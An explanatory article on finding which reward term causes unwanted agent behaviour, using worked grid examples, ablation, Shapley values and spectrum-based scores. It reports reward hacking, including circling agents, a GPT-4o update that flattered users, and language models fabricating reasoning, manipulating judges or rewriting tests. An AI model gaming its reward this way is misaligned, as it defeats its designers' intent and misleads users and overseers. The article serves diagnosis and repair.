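# Localizing which part of a reward function causes unwanted agent behaviour

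## Reward functions, their parts, and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated robot body or a conversation with a user. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and the environment moves to its next state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and is now usually a neural network. A training algorithm runs the policy repeatedly and adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Each run from start to finish is called an episode.

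People write the reward function themselves or train another network to produce the reward, and the agent drifts towards whatever earns the most reward. Sometimes this differs from what they intended. For example, a boat in a racing game circles to collect points, or a chatbot flatters its users. Someone then has to find out which part of the reward caused the behaviour, and a reward can have twenty or more parts.

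The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less. Write R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on for the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma) for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The return is then

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return. The value of a policy is the return it earns on average, since both the environment and the policy may involve chance. The value of a state is the average return from that state onward. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey, that a task that may go on forever needs a discount below 1 to keep the sum finite. A constant reward r at every step then adds up to r/(1 − γ). For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far,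 the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the episode is one complete response. Every episode ends, so nearly all training set-ups leave γ at 1.

### The parts of a reward

Designers rarely have one number that captures what they want, so they add several together:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ = Σ wᵢrᵢ

Each rᵢ is a reward term, and its weight wᵢ sets how much it counts. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) used this form in *Inverse Reward Design*, with measured features of a robot's path as the terms. They distinguished the weights a designer writes down from the weights that would express what the designer intends. The agent trains only on the written weights, which define the proxy reward.

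Because the return is a sum, a policy's value is the weighted total of what each reward term contributes over time. The agent's behaviour can't be divided by term in the same way, because training fits a single policy to the whole sum. Changing one weight can therefore change what the agent does everywhere.

Robotics papers print their reward terms and weights in tables, but the weights alone are a poor guide to which term matters. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) lists four terms for controlling a humanoid robot's lower body. Matching the commanded walking speed has weight 1.2, and matching the commanded turning rate has weight 1.1. The squared roll and pitch rates of the robot's base have weight −0.6, and the squared joint torques have weight −4 × 10⁻⁶. The torque weight is small, but it multiplies a large number. If twelve joints each exerted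 50 newton-metres, the squares would sum to 30,000 and the penalty would be 0.12, a tenth of the most that the walking-speed term can give in one step.

Humanoid rewards often have more than twenty terms, which makes them hard to tune, according to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own walking reward has fewer than ten, including one that the robot earns on every step for not having fallen. The penalties grow during training as episodes get longer, so a penalty that hardly matters at the start may matter a good deal by the end.

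Many terms apply only in certain circumstances, called reward conditions. In code, a reward condition is typically an if-statement or equivalent arithmetic. *FORGE* (2026), also about humanoid walking, has a term with weight 4.0 that encourages full ground support when the commanded speed is near zero. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), about language-model agents that use tools, the reward is a safety score plus a formatting score minus a length penalty. The penalty for a turn of L tokens is max(0, (L − 400)/400), which is zero up to 400 tokens and 0.5 at 600.

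A condition can also make one term depend on another. In *OpenReward* (2025), a model that judges long answers earns a bonus for using tools only if its final judgment is correct. When the researchers removed that condition, the model searched far too much, and when they rewarded only the final outcome, it searched too little.

A reward that applies only under one condition can still teach behaviour that spreads beyond it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The signal applied only under that personality, but as creature mentions rose under the Nerdy prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

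For language models, the parts of a reward are often criteria in a rubric, a checklist in ordinary language that another model uses to score each response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the reward for a response y to a prompt x as Σ wₖ s(cₖ, x, y), where s is the score on criterion cₖ and wₖ is its weight. Each scored criterion is a term in this weighted sum, and the criterion's wording states the condition for earning it. Some systems generate a new rubric for every prompt, so the terms can change from one prompt to the next. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a weighted sum is the most common way to combine the scores. People can read such a reward criterion by criterion, which they cannot do with a single learned score.

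Chatbot developers also combine whole reward signals from different sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and says that the set of signals and "their relative weighting" shape the final behaviour. In late April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update trained with an additional signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down. This diagnosis is plausible but imprecise, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, each change had looked beneficial individually, and OpenAI does not report an ablation, in which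 it would retrain the model with only the new signal removed.

### Shaping and hacking

Some reward terms are there only to help the agent learn. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an untrained agent may never reach it and so have nothing to learn from. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to make the task easier. The agent then trains on R + F, where R is the original reward and F is the intermediate rewards.

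Shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide learning, has caused unwanted behaviour since at least the 1990s. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the theory of shaping, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 account of an experiment in which they rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for driving towards a goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the half of each lap that faced the goal and lost none on the other half. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces well-known shaping "bugs" to extra rewards that lack a particular mathematical form, called potential-based shaping.

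The bicycle is a case of reward hacking: earning high reward in a way that defeats what the designers meant the reward to encourage. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J be the value of a policy under the true reward and J̃ its value under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

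J̃(π) < J̃(π′) and J(π) > J(π′)

In words, it is possible to move to a policy that scores better on the proxy and is in fact worse.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms. Cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but the proxy gives 1 for each. This proxy is safe, because no set of rooms scores higher on it while being worth less. If the kitchen's true worth rises to 3, the proxy still scores the attic plus bedroom above the kitchen alone, by 2 to 1, although the kitchen is worth more, 3 against 2.5. The proxy has the right terms with the right signs, but the wrong proportions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) recounts a 2022 taxonomy by Pan and colleagues that calls this kind of error "misweighting". The other classes are ontological errors, where the proxy measures a poor stand-in for the right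 concept, and scope errors, where it covers only part of the situations that matter.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that if every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Practically every proxy is therefore hackable under this definition. The definition is deliberately conservative, since it requires only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, whether or not training would lead to it. A designer with a misbehaving agent already knows that training led to such a change.

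*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes hacks in large language models that range from padded or flattering answers, through fabricated reasoning, to manipulating the judge or rewriting the tests. Yang and colleagues connect the problem to reward shaping, where each extra term may speed up learning but also gives the policy one more thing to exploit.

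Programmers have a similar problem when a program fails a test and the cause could be in any of thousands of lines. They narrow the search with fault localization methods, such as ranking lines by how often failing runs execute them, or deleting pieces and rerunning the test until only the parts needed to reproduce the failure remain. A hand-written reward is a short program with separable parts, so reward designers might borrow these methods, although rerunning the test usually means training the agent again.

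### The circling agent

The following example is constructed, with numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. An agent moves about a grid. The move that reaches the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. Every other move earns 0.02, a shaping bonus that the designer added to get the agent to explore. The discount factor is 0.99 and there is no time limit. (The behaviour is realistic: Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, saw an agent walk in circles for a step bonus of this size in a grid task called DoorKey.)

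An agent that circles for ever earns

0.02 + 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.99² × 0.02 + … = 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2

The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it reaches the goal, and only then. From ten moves away, the direct route collects nine bonuses and then a slightly discounted goal reward, for a total of just under 1.1. Circling is worth nearly twice as much, so the best policy under this reward never reaches the goal.

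How small would the bonus have to be? Call it b, and call the goal reward g. Putting off the goal by one move earns b and shrinks the goal reward from g to γg, a loss of (1 − γ)g. Delay therefore pays whenever

b > (1 − γ)g

The comparison is the same at every step, so if one delay pays then so does the next, and the agent goes on delaying for ever. The infinite sum leads to the same place, since b/(1 − γ) > g is the same inequality rearranged. Here the threshold is 0.01 and the bonus is double that. The distance to the goal drops out entirely. (If the final move earned the bonus as well, the threshold would be (1 − γ)g/γ, or about 0.0101.)

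A time limit reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the best policy is then to collect bonuses and step onto the goal just before time runs out. With γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, the threshold falls to zero, so any positive bonus per step makes delay worthwhile.

All of this describes the best policy for the reward, which a given training run may not find. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is well known to settle on suboptimal policies. An agent that happens to reach the goal early in training might learn to keep going there, while one trained with the same code but a different random seed might learn to circle.

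Neither term is wrong in kind. The goal reward is plainly right, and a small bonus for moving might well help an untrained agent. The trouble is the ratio b/g, which has to stay below 1 − γ. Doubling both terms would change nothing. Several different edits do work:

| Change | Value of circling for ever | Value of the direct route (ten moves) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.09 |
| Cut the bonus to 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
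| Remove the bonus | 0 | 0.91 |
| Pay the bonus for the first 20 moves only | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Raise the goal reward to 3 | 2.00 | 2.91 |
| Lower the discount factor to 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Every edit in the table makes the direct route worth more than endless circling, but the resulting agents differ. With the capped bonus, the best policy still wanders for a while, but turns back in time to reach the goal just as the moves that earn the bonus run out. Removing the bonus also removes whatever help it gave with exploration. Lowering the discount factor changes no reward term. A method that identified the move bonus as the cause would give the designer something useful to change, but tripling the goal reward and leaving the bonus alone would also stop the circling.

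## Deciding whether the reward is at fault, and what it means for one term to be the cause

An agent may misbehave because its reward function is wrong, because it failed to learn from a good one, or because the simulator it trained in has a bug. Searching through the reward terms helps only in the first case. To tell a bad reward from bad learning, the designer can compare the return that an example of the desired behaviour would earn under the reward function with the return for what the agent actually did. If the agent's behaviour earns at least as much, the reward is at fault, because even a perfect learning algorithm would not favour the desired behaviour. If the desired behaviour earns more, the reward ranks the two correctly and the learning algorithm failed to find the better one.

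Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls this the Optimization Verification test and applies it to a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off. Suppose its landings are bumpier than a human pilot's. If the reward function scores the pilot's flight above the agent's, the learning algorithm needs work. Otherwise, the reward function does. The comparison flight only has to be better than the agent's, so it could also come from a hand-written controller or an older policy. For a chatbot, someone could write a good answer and score it with the same reward function. When a system makes many errors, Ng suggests running the test on each one and counting how many come from each source. If 95% come from the scoring function, a better search for high scores can remove only about 5% of the errors.

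Because the reward is a sum, the comparison can also be made term by term. For the circling agent, going straight to the goal earns 0.91 from the goal reward and 0.17 from the move bonus, while circling forever earns 2.00 from the bonus alone. The bonus accounts for all of circling's advantage. This calculation needs no retraining, but it doesn't show what the agent would do with a smaller bonus or none.

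Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, gives a case where identical behaviour has opposite explanations. An agent on a five-by-five grid can reach a goal worth 10 in eight moves, or a pit in four. Every other move costs 0.1, the discount factor is 0.95, and either destination ends the episode. The pit normally costs 10. When Jueng changed that to a reward of 5, the agent ended up in a pit with all ten seeds. The same happened with a reward of 20. The route to the goal has a discounted return of 6.38, and the route to a pit with reward P has a return of

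−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) + 0.95³ × P

This comes to about 4.0 for P = 5 and 16.9 for P = 20, and above P = 7.774 it exceeds the value of the goal. So with a pit reward of 20, the agent was right to head for the pit under the reward it had. With a pit reward of 5, the goal was still worth more, but the agent kept falling into the nearer pit, which ended the episode before it could discover anything better. Jueng admits to first misreading this as reward hacking.

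The comparison has to use the same discount factor as training. Without discounting, the goal route is worth 9.3 and the pit route P − 0.3, so the crossover moves up to P = 9.6. Anyone who compared undiscounted totals for a pit reward of 8 would conclude that the learning algorithm had failed, when the agent had found the better route under the discount used in training.

The test can also pass a faulty reward. It shows only that the reward scores one good behaviour above one bad one, and a third behaviour, worse than either, might score higher than both. If the designer then improves the learning algorithm, the agent may find that third behaviour.

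Agents can also fail in situations they never trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this can happen even with a perfectly specified reward. Suppose an agent trains only on levels with the exit on the right and learns to go right. On a level with the exit on the left, the reward correctly prefers reaching the exit, so the test points to the learning algorithm. But the agent may have already found the best behaviour on every training level, in which case more training on those levels wouldn't help. Running the test on the training levels too would show whether it had.

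### Faults in the simulator and the code

In the Stanford lecture slides *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng checks the simulator before comparing the pilot's score with the agent's. If the helicopter flies well in simulation but badly in reality, the problem is in the simulator.

Bugs in the training program are harder to place. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) reviewed 2,787 posts and code-repository entries in which developers discussed reinforcement learning problems, and sorted the real faults into 48 types. Eight concern the reward function, such as choosing poor weights, rewarding the agent too rarely, writing a reward that doesn't cover everything the agent might do, scaling rewards wrongly, choosing a bad discount factor, and mishandling the end of an episode when adding shaping. The other types include too little exploration, too short a training run and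 wrong signals for when an episode has ended. Most of the types therefore don't concern the reward function, though these counts don't show how often each fault occurs.

Some tools look for these faults automatically. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, built one that monitors a training run and warns when the actions, rewards or network updates look abnormal. They tested it on 12 real faults from 11 Stack Overflow posts, and it diagnosed 10 of them. Most were in exploration, network updates or the handling of the end of an episode. One of the two misses was a wrong calculation of the discounted reward. RLExplorer doesn't check that calculation because there are many valid ways to do it, but it did warn that the agent's reward remained far below the maximum.

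None of the 12 faults was a badly designed reward, so the 83% doesn't carry over to reward hacking. An agent that exploits its reward tends to earn a lot of it steadily, just as in healthy training. RLExplorer checks for agents that keep returning to the same states, so it would probably detect the circling agent. However, its explanation for that symptom is that the agent may be stuck in a local optimum and need more exploration, which is wrong here because circling is the best policy under the agent's reward.

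Another possibility is that the learner never received the reward the designer wrote. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) studied set-ups in which the environment runs in one program and the learning algorithm in another. They corrupted what passed between the two, for example by zeroing rewards or repeating old observations. When they corrupted up to a tenth of the values, a check on whether the agent's return had improved enough during training caught at most one run in ten. When they zeroed every reward on two tasks that give only penalties, the training log showed a return of 0, the best possible. On one of those tasks, balancing a pendulum, the policies' true returns were between −1,196 and −1,639.

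This sort of fault also turns up outside experiments. Gou and Lu list a version of the Tianshou software library that dropped any reward an agent earned while its opponent was moving. To catch such faults, they record every step on both sides and compare the records. On the three tasks where they did this, the comparison found the fault in all 585 corrupted runs, and it added about 3% to training time on the pendulum task. It can't detect a mistake inside the environment, such as a wrong formula in the reward code, because both sides would record the same wrong number.

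*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) presents a method that can identify which physical constant in a simulator is wrong. The method starts from equations that a correct simulator must satisfy, such as cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 for a joint angle θ, or the conservation of energy in a frictionless pendulum, and checks which one the suspect simulator violates. It then recovers the equation that the simulator's data do satisfy, and tries to explain the difference by changing one physical constant at a time. If the only change that fits is a mass of 1.3 instead of the specified 1.0, the mass is the faulty constant.

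Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael injected 15 faults into simulations of a two-link pendulum and a robot arm. With noise-free data, the method identified the violated equation every time, and named the right constant for all seven faults that were a single wrong constant. With a small amount of noise, it identified the equation for 12 of the 15 faults and the constant for two of the seven. A standard statistical test, given the same list of equations, found the violated one for 14 of the 15 faults, almost as many as the method found without noise. Most of the method's success at finding the equation therefore came from having a list of parts that could be checked separately. The terms of a hand-written reward already form such a list, but a reward term has no equation it must satisfy, so the designer has to judge it by what agents do with and without it.

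### Cause as a difference between training runs

Suppose the reward does turn out to be at fault. The most useful definition of a cause is then counterfactual: a reward term is a cause of the failure if training without it would have made the failure less likely. Write N for the full set of reward terms, and p(S) for the probability that an agent trained on only the terms in S shows the unwanted behaviour. The probability is over seeds, the random starting points of training runs. The effect of term i is

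p(N) − p(N without i)

The effect of changing a weight is the failure probability under the old weight minus the failure probability under the new one. Either kind of change can stop the agent from circling, so it helps to try both.

This definition depends on a failure test, a rule that decides whether a trained agent shows the unwanted behaviour. The test should be based on the agent's behaviour rather than its return, since removing a term changes the return even if the agent behaves exactly as before. If the test counts every agent that doesn't reach the goal as a failure, removing the goal reward will itself cause failures, so it is simpler to keep the plainly necessary terms and vary only the suspected ones.

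If a designer removes a reward term, retrains once and gets a better agent, the improvement may come only from a different random seed. In Gou and Lu's experiments on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, corrupting a single value changed the final return by a median of 85, while the standard deviation between runs that differed only in their seed was 146.

Thomas and colleagues faced this problem when they deliberately altered training programs to see whether tests would detect the changes. For each combination of task and algorithm, they trained ten ordinary agents, then trained altered agents with the same ten seeds. They compared each pair over a series of test episodes using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split this uneven if the alteration made no difference. They counted an alteration as detected if at least half the pairs differed. They excluded pairs in which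 the altered agent did better. Those pairs are the ones of interest when debugging a reward, but the rest of the design can be used unchanged.

The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the effect. If nine out of ten agents fail with a term and one out of ten fails without it, chance is a poor explanation (p ≈ 0.001 on Fisher's test). Three out of ten against one out of ten is almost no evidence of an effect (p ≈ 0.58). To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 30% to 10%, a designer would need about 60 training runs with the term and 60 without it. Running more test episodes on the same few agents doesn't help much, because it measures those agents more precisely but doesn't show how agents trained from other seeds would behave.

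Removing a term also changes the overall scale of the reward, and Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that scale strongly affects training. The failure might go away only because the scale changed. Rescaling the remaining terms and training again would help rule this out.

### When two terms are involved

Removing one reward term at a time can mislead when terms interact. In both constructed cases below, agents trained with neither term A nor term B never fail, and agents trained with both fail 90% of the time.

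| | Terms combine | Either term is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with neither term | 0% | 0% |
| Failure rate with A only | 10% | 90% |
| Failure rate with B only | 10% | 90% |
| Failure rate with both | 90% | 90% |
| Effect of removing A | 80 points | 0 points |
| Effect of removing B | 80 points | 0 points |
| Sum of the two effects | 160 points | 0 points |

In the first case, the effects of the two removals add up to 160 percentage points, although there are only 90 to explain. Most of the failure comes from the combination of the two terms, and removing either one breaks up that combination, so the sum counts its effect twice. In the second case, removing either term alone changes nothing because the other is enough to cause the failure. A designer who tried each removal separately would conclude that both terms were harmless.

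Both cases could easily arise in real rewards. In the circling agent's grid, circling becomes optimal once the bonuses for each move add up to more than 0.01. Two bonuses of 0.008 make circling optimal only in combination. With two bonuses of 0.02, circling is still optimal after either one is deleted.

Removing terms one after another, and measuring each drop from the previous result, keeps their effects from adding up to more or less than the total drop. Ng does this with a spam filter whose accuracy falls from 99.9% to 94% as its components are removed. The drops add up to 5.9 points, but the size of each depends on the order of removal. In the first case above, whichever term is removed first gets 80 points and the other gets 10.

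The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, averages over every possible order. For n terms, the share of term i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |K|! (n − |K| − 1)! / n! ] × [ p(K ∪ {i}) − p(K) ]

The sum runs over every set K of terms that leaves out i, and |K| is the number of terms in K. The second bracket is the increase in failures from adding i to K. The first is the proportion of orders in which exactly the terms in K come before i. With two terms, each of the two possible sets gets a weight of one half:

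- When the terms combine, A's share is ½ × (10 − 0) + ½ × (90 − 10) = 5 + 40 = 45 points.
- When either term is enough, A's share is ½ × (90 − 0) + ½ × (90 − 90) = 45 + 0 = 45 points.

B's share is also 45 in both cases, so the shares add up to 90 as they should. Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) note that the Shapley value is the only rule with all four of the following properties, in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which adapts it to divide credit among a team of agents. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable terms get equal shares, and a term that never makes a difference gets zero. The fourth property is additivity, which means that if a designer adds two measures of failure, each term's share is the sum of its shares under the two measures.

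These requirements are sensible for dividing blame fairly, but a designer wants to know what to change. The Shapley shares are identical in the two cases, even though the repairs differ. When the terms combine to cause the failure, deleting either one cuts the failure rate to 10%. When either term is enough to cause it, the designer has to address both. The four failure rates in the table distinguish the two cases, so with two or three suspect terms it seems better to report those rates than the shares.

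With many terms, nobody could measure all the rates, because the number of sets doubles with each additional term. Five suspected terms require 32 rewards, or 320 training runs at ten seeds each, which is feasible for a small simulated task. Twenty terms require over a million rewards and over ten million runs. Sampling some of the orders at random reduces the number of runs, but each sampled order of twenty terms still requires training on up to 19 more rewards. Researchers who apply Shapley values to an already trained agent's value function avoid the retraining, but they measure a different quantity.

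### One behaviour, many possible rewards

Even a complete table of failure rates describes the reward as someone happened to write it. Quite different terms can produce the same preferences. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the simplest example: multiplying the whole reward by a positive number never changes which policies are best. A less obvious one is potential-based shaping. It starts from a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward

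F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three moves, through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel in the discounted sum, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy is still the best. For episodes that end, the designer gets the same result by setting the final state's potential to zero. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that an extra reward of any other form may change the best policy unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

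A potential-based shaping term can seem responsible for unwanted behaviour in a reward log even when it isn't. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, with γ = 0.99. An agent that stands still ten steps away earns 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 on every step, for a discounted total of 10 over an endless episode. Walking to the goal earns the same total, since −Φ(s₀) is 10. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misstatement on this point by explaining that agents moving in a loop may collect positive shaping rewards, but that these rewards give the loop no advantage. Deleting the distance term would leave the best policy unchanged, even though the log shows an idle agent collecting 0.1 per step from it.

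The circling agent's reward shows that the choice of terms can change which one seems to be at fault. We can add potential-based shaping to it, with Φ = 2 everywhere except at the goal, where Φ = 0. The shaping adds 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.02 to each ordinary move, which cancels the bonus. It adds 0 − 2 = −2 to the final move, which turns the goal reward of 1 into −1. The new reward has no move bonus, only a penalty for reaching the goal, but it ranks every policy exactly as the old one did. The obvious fault is the bonus in the original reward and the sign of the goal term in the shaped one.

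This is tolerable for a designer who has the code, because the written terms are the ones they can edit. It is a bigger problem for anyone trying to infer a reward from behaviour alone. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues the changes to a reward that behaviour can't reveal.

The rule about final states is easy to break, and breaking it is one of the eight reward faults in Thomas and colleagues' list. For example, a reward of 0.98 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise is harmless. Shaping with a constant potential of −2 adds 0.02 to each ordinary move. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the goal, the final move gains 2 and the agent still does best by going there. If the designer forgets to do this, the final move gains only 0.02, and the result is the circling agent's reward.

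Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best, but it can change which policy a real training run finds. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, it is equivalent to changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. Those estimates can speed up learning considerably. On the two-link pendulum, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael improved the area under the learning curve from −147.8 to −91.3 with a potential based on energy. Potentials computed with a mass wrong by up to 100% did just as well. By the same mechanism, a badly chosen potential could leave a short training run with a worse policy.

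So a term can be a cause in the counterfactual sense even when the reward ranks the desired behaviour above what the agent did. In Jueng's example, the agent learned to reach the goal when the pit's reward was −10 but failed when it was 5, although the goal still ranked above the pit. Better exploration might have fixed the problem without any change to the reward. The pit's reward and poor exploration are both correct diagnoses, and the designer can choose whichever is easier to fix.

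### Terms that are missing

Methods that delete terms can only search among the terms in the reward, so they can't locate a fault caused by a missing term. The bicycle agent's reward lacked a penalty for riding away from the goal. Deleting the reward for progress would probably stop the circling, and a failure test based only on circling would count this as a success. But the deletion would also remove the guidance that the designers added the term to provide.

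*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) is the source of the division into misweighted, ontological and scope errors, which helps show where deleting a term works. The study trained agents on nine faulty proxy rewards across four environments and evaluated them with the true reward. Retraining with different weights can find a misweighting. For an ontological error, deletion may identify the faulty term but can't supply the right measurement. For a scope error, deletion could make the behaviour worse, because the term is correct within the range it covers. The study also recorded whether behaviour changed suddenly as models became more capable. If it does, a term that seems harmless in a small network may not be harmless in a larger one.

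Comparing desired and actual behaviour term by term can expose an omission without any retraining. Suppose a robot sometimes knocks over furniture, and every reward term has the same value for a run with a collision and an otherwise identical run without one. Then no choice of weights can give the careful run a higher reward, and the designer has to add a new term. A fault localization method should be able to report this. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael's method can do so for simulators. When they injected seven faults that no single constant could explain, it reported that none did, whereas a simpler method would have named the constant that came closest.

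## Ranking reward terms by how often they go with failure

Measuring a term's effect by retraining takes dozens of runs, so a designer with twenty terms needs a way to choose which to test first. The designer can start with the logs of episodes the agent has already played, which require no retraining. Programmers do something similar with spectrum-based fault localization. They run a program on many tests and record which parts each test executed (this record is the "spectrum"). Parts that ran mostly in failed tests get high scores, and the programmers inspect the highest-scoring parts first. Automated program repair tools still widely use these scores, according to *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026).

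A part's score depends on four counts. Suppose that F tests fail and P tests pass, and that the part runs in f of the failing tests and p of the passing ones. Two of the best-known formulas are

Tarantula = (f/F) / (f/F + p/P)

Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + p))

Tarantula compares the proportion of failing tests that run the part with the proportion of passing tests that do. A part gets 0.5 if the two proportions are equal and 1 if only failing tests run it. Ochiai is the geometric mean of f/F, the share of failing tests that run the part, and f/(f + p), the share of tests running the part that fail. It gives a part 1 only if every failing test runs the part and no passing test does. *Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) cites a 1957 study of soles and related fishes around Japan as the source of the formula. *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (2026)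 recounts that Ochiai has been more accurate than Tarantula on several benchmarks.

*VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small program that calculates a fee. One line adds 20% of the amount when it should add 10%. Two of the five tests fail. Both failing tests run the faulty line and no passing test does, so its Tarantula score is 1. The if-statement just above it is correct, but it scores 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75 because both failing tests and one of the three passing tests run it. Three blocks that every test runs each score 0.5.

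### Applying the scores to a reward

For a reward function, episodes replace tests and reward terms replace program parts. In a constructed example, an agent in a grid has to reach a goal before time runs out. It earns 1 for reaching the goal, 0.02 for every move and 0.1 for picking up a key that opens a shortcut. It loses 1 if it falls into a trap, which ends the episode. The designer logs 100 episodes. The agent reaches the goal in 60, runs out of time in 38 and falls into the trap in 2.

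| What the log records | Failing episodes (of 40) | Passing episodes (of 60) | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step bonus supplies most of the return | 38 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Step bonus is active at all | 40 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Key bonus is active | 30 | 55 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Trap penalty is active | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Goal reward is active | 0 | 60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The step bonus, in the first row, has an Ochiai score of 38/√(40 × 44) = 0.91, well above the key bonus at 30/√(40 × 85) = 0.51. The step bonus looks like the cause only because the designer recorded how much of the return it supplied. Recording only whether it was active gives 40/√(40 × 100) = 0.63. Any other term that was active in every episode would get the same score, whatever the term does, because the formula then reduces to the square root of the failure rate. This would be a serious problem in robotics,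 where terms such as speed tracking and joint torque are non-zero on practically every step.

Logging each term's share of the return is easy, since the reward code already calculates every term. The designer still has to decide how large a share makes a term active. Requiring more than half of the return works for four terms, but with twenty there may be no term that large. Alternatively, a term can count as active in an episode when its share is above its median across all episodes. Each term is then active in about half the episodes, and the ranking depends only on how many of those episodes failed. Penalties complicate the calculation because large positive and negative terms can cancel, leaving a return near zero. Calculating shares from the terms' absolute values avoids this.

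Tarantula ranks the trap penalty first based on two episodes. Ochiai ranks it low because it was active in few of the failures. But Ochiai can also rank a penalty misleadingly high. Suppose the designer had added a penalty for running out of time. It would be active in 38 failing episodes and no passing ones, giving it an Ochiai score of 0.97, higher than the step bonus. It would score highly because it applies whenever the agent runs out of time, even though it discourages that failure.

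A penalty that causes a failure may get the lowest possible score. If a robot learns to stand still because the collision penalty is too large, it never collides in the failing episodes, so the penalty scores zero. The term-by-term comparison with desired behaviour in the previous section handles both cases correctly, because it counts an avoided penalty as an advantage of standing still. So it seems best to rank only the positive terms this way and to check the penalties with that comparison.

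A more basic difference is that a faulty line of code usually causes failures in the runs that execute it, while a reward term acts through training and so can change what the agent does in episodes where the term never applies. A term can also be active in failing episodes without contributing to the failure. For example, an agent that runs out of time because it never learned to find the goal would still collect step bonuses until the end, and the log would look just like the table above. The shaping term from the previous section, which gives an idle agent 0.1 per step without making idleness more attractive, would also rank near the top.

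The method also needs both passing and failing episodes. If a fully trained agent circles every time, P is zero and Tarantula is undefined. Ochiai becomes √(f/F), which only measures how often each term is active. The designer could take passing episodes from earlier in training or from another seed. But if all the passes come from one agent and all the failures from another, 100 episodes compare only two agents, which may differ for reasons unrelated to any term.

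### Ranking places and decisions

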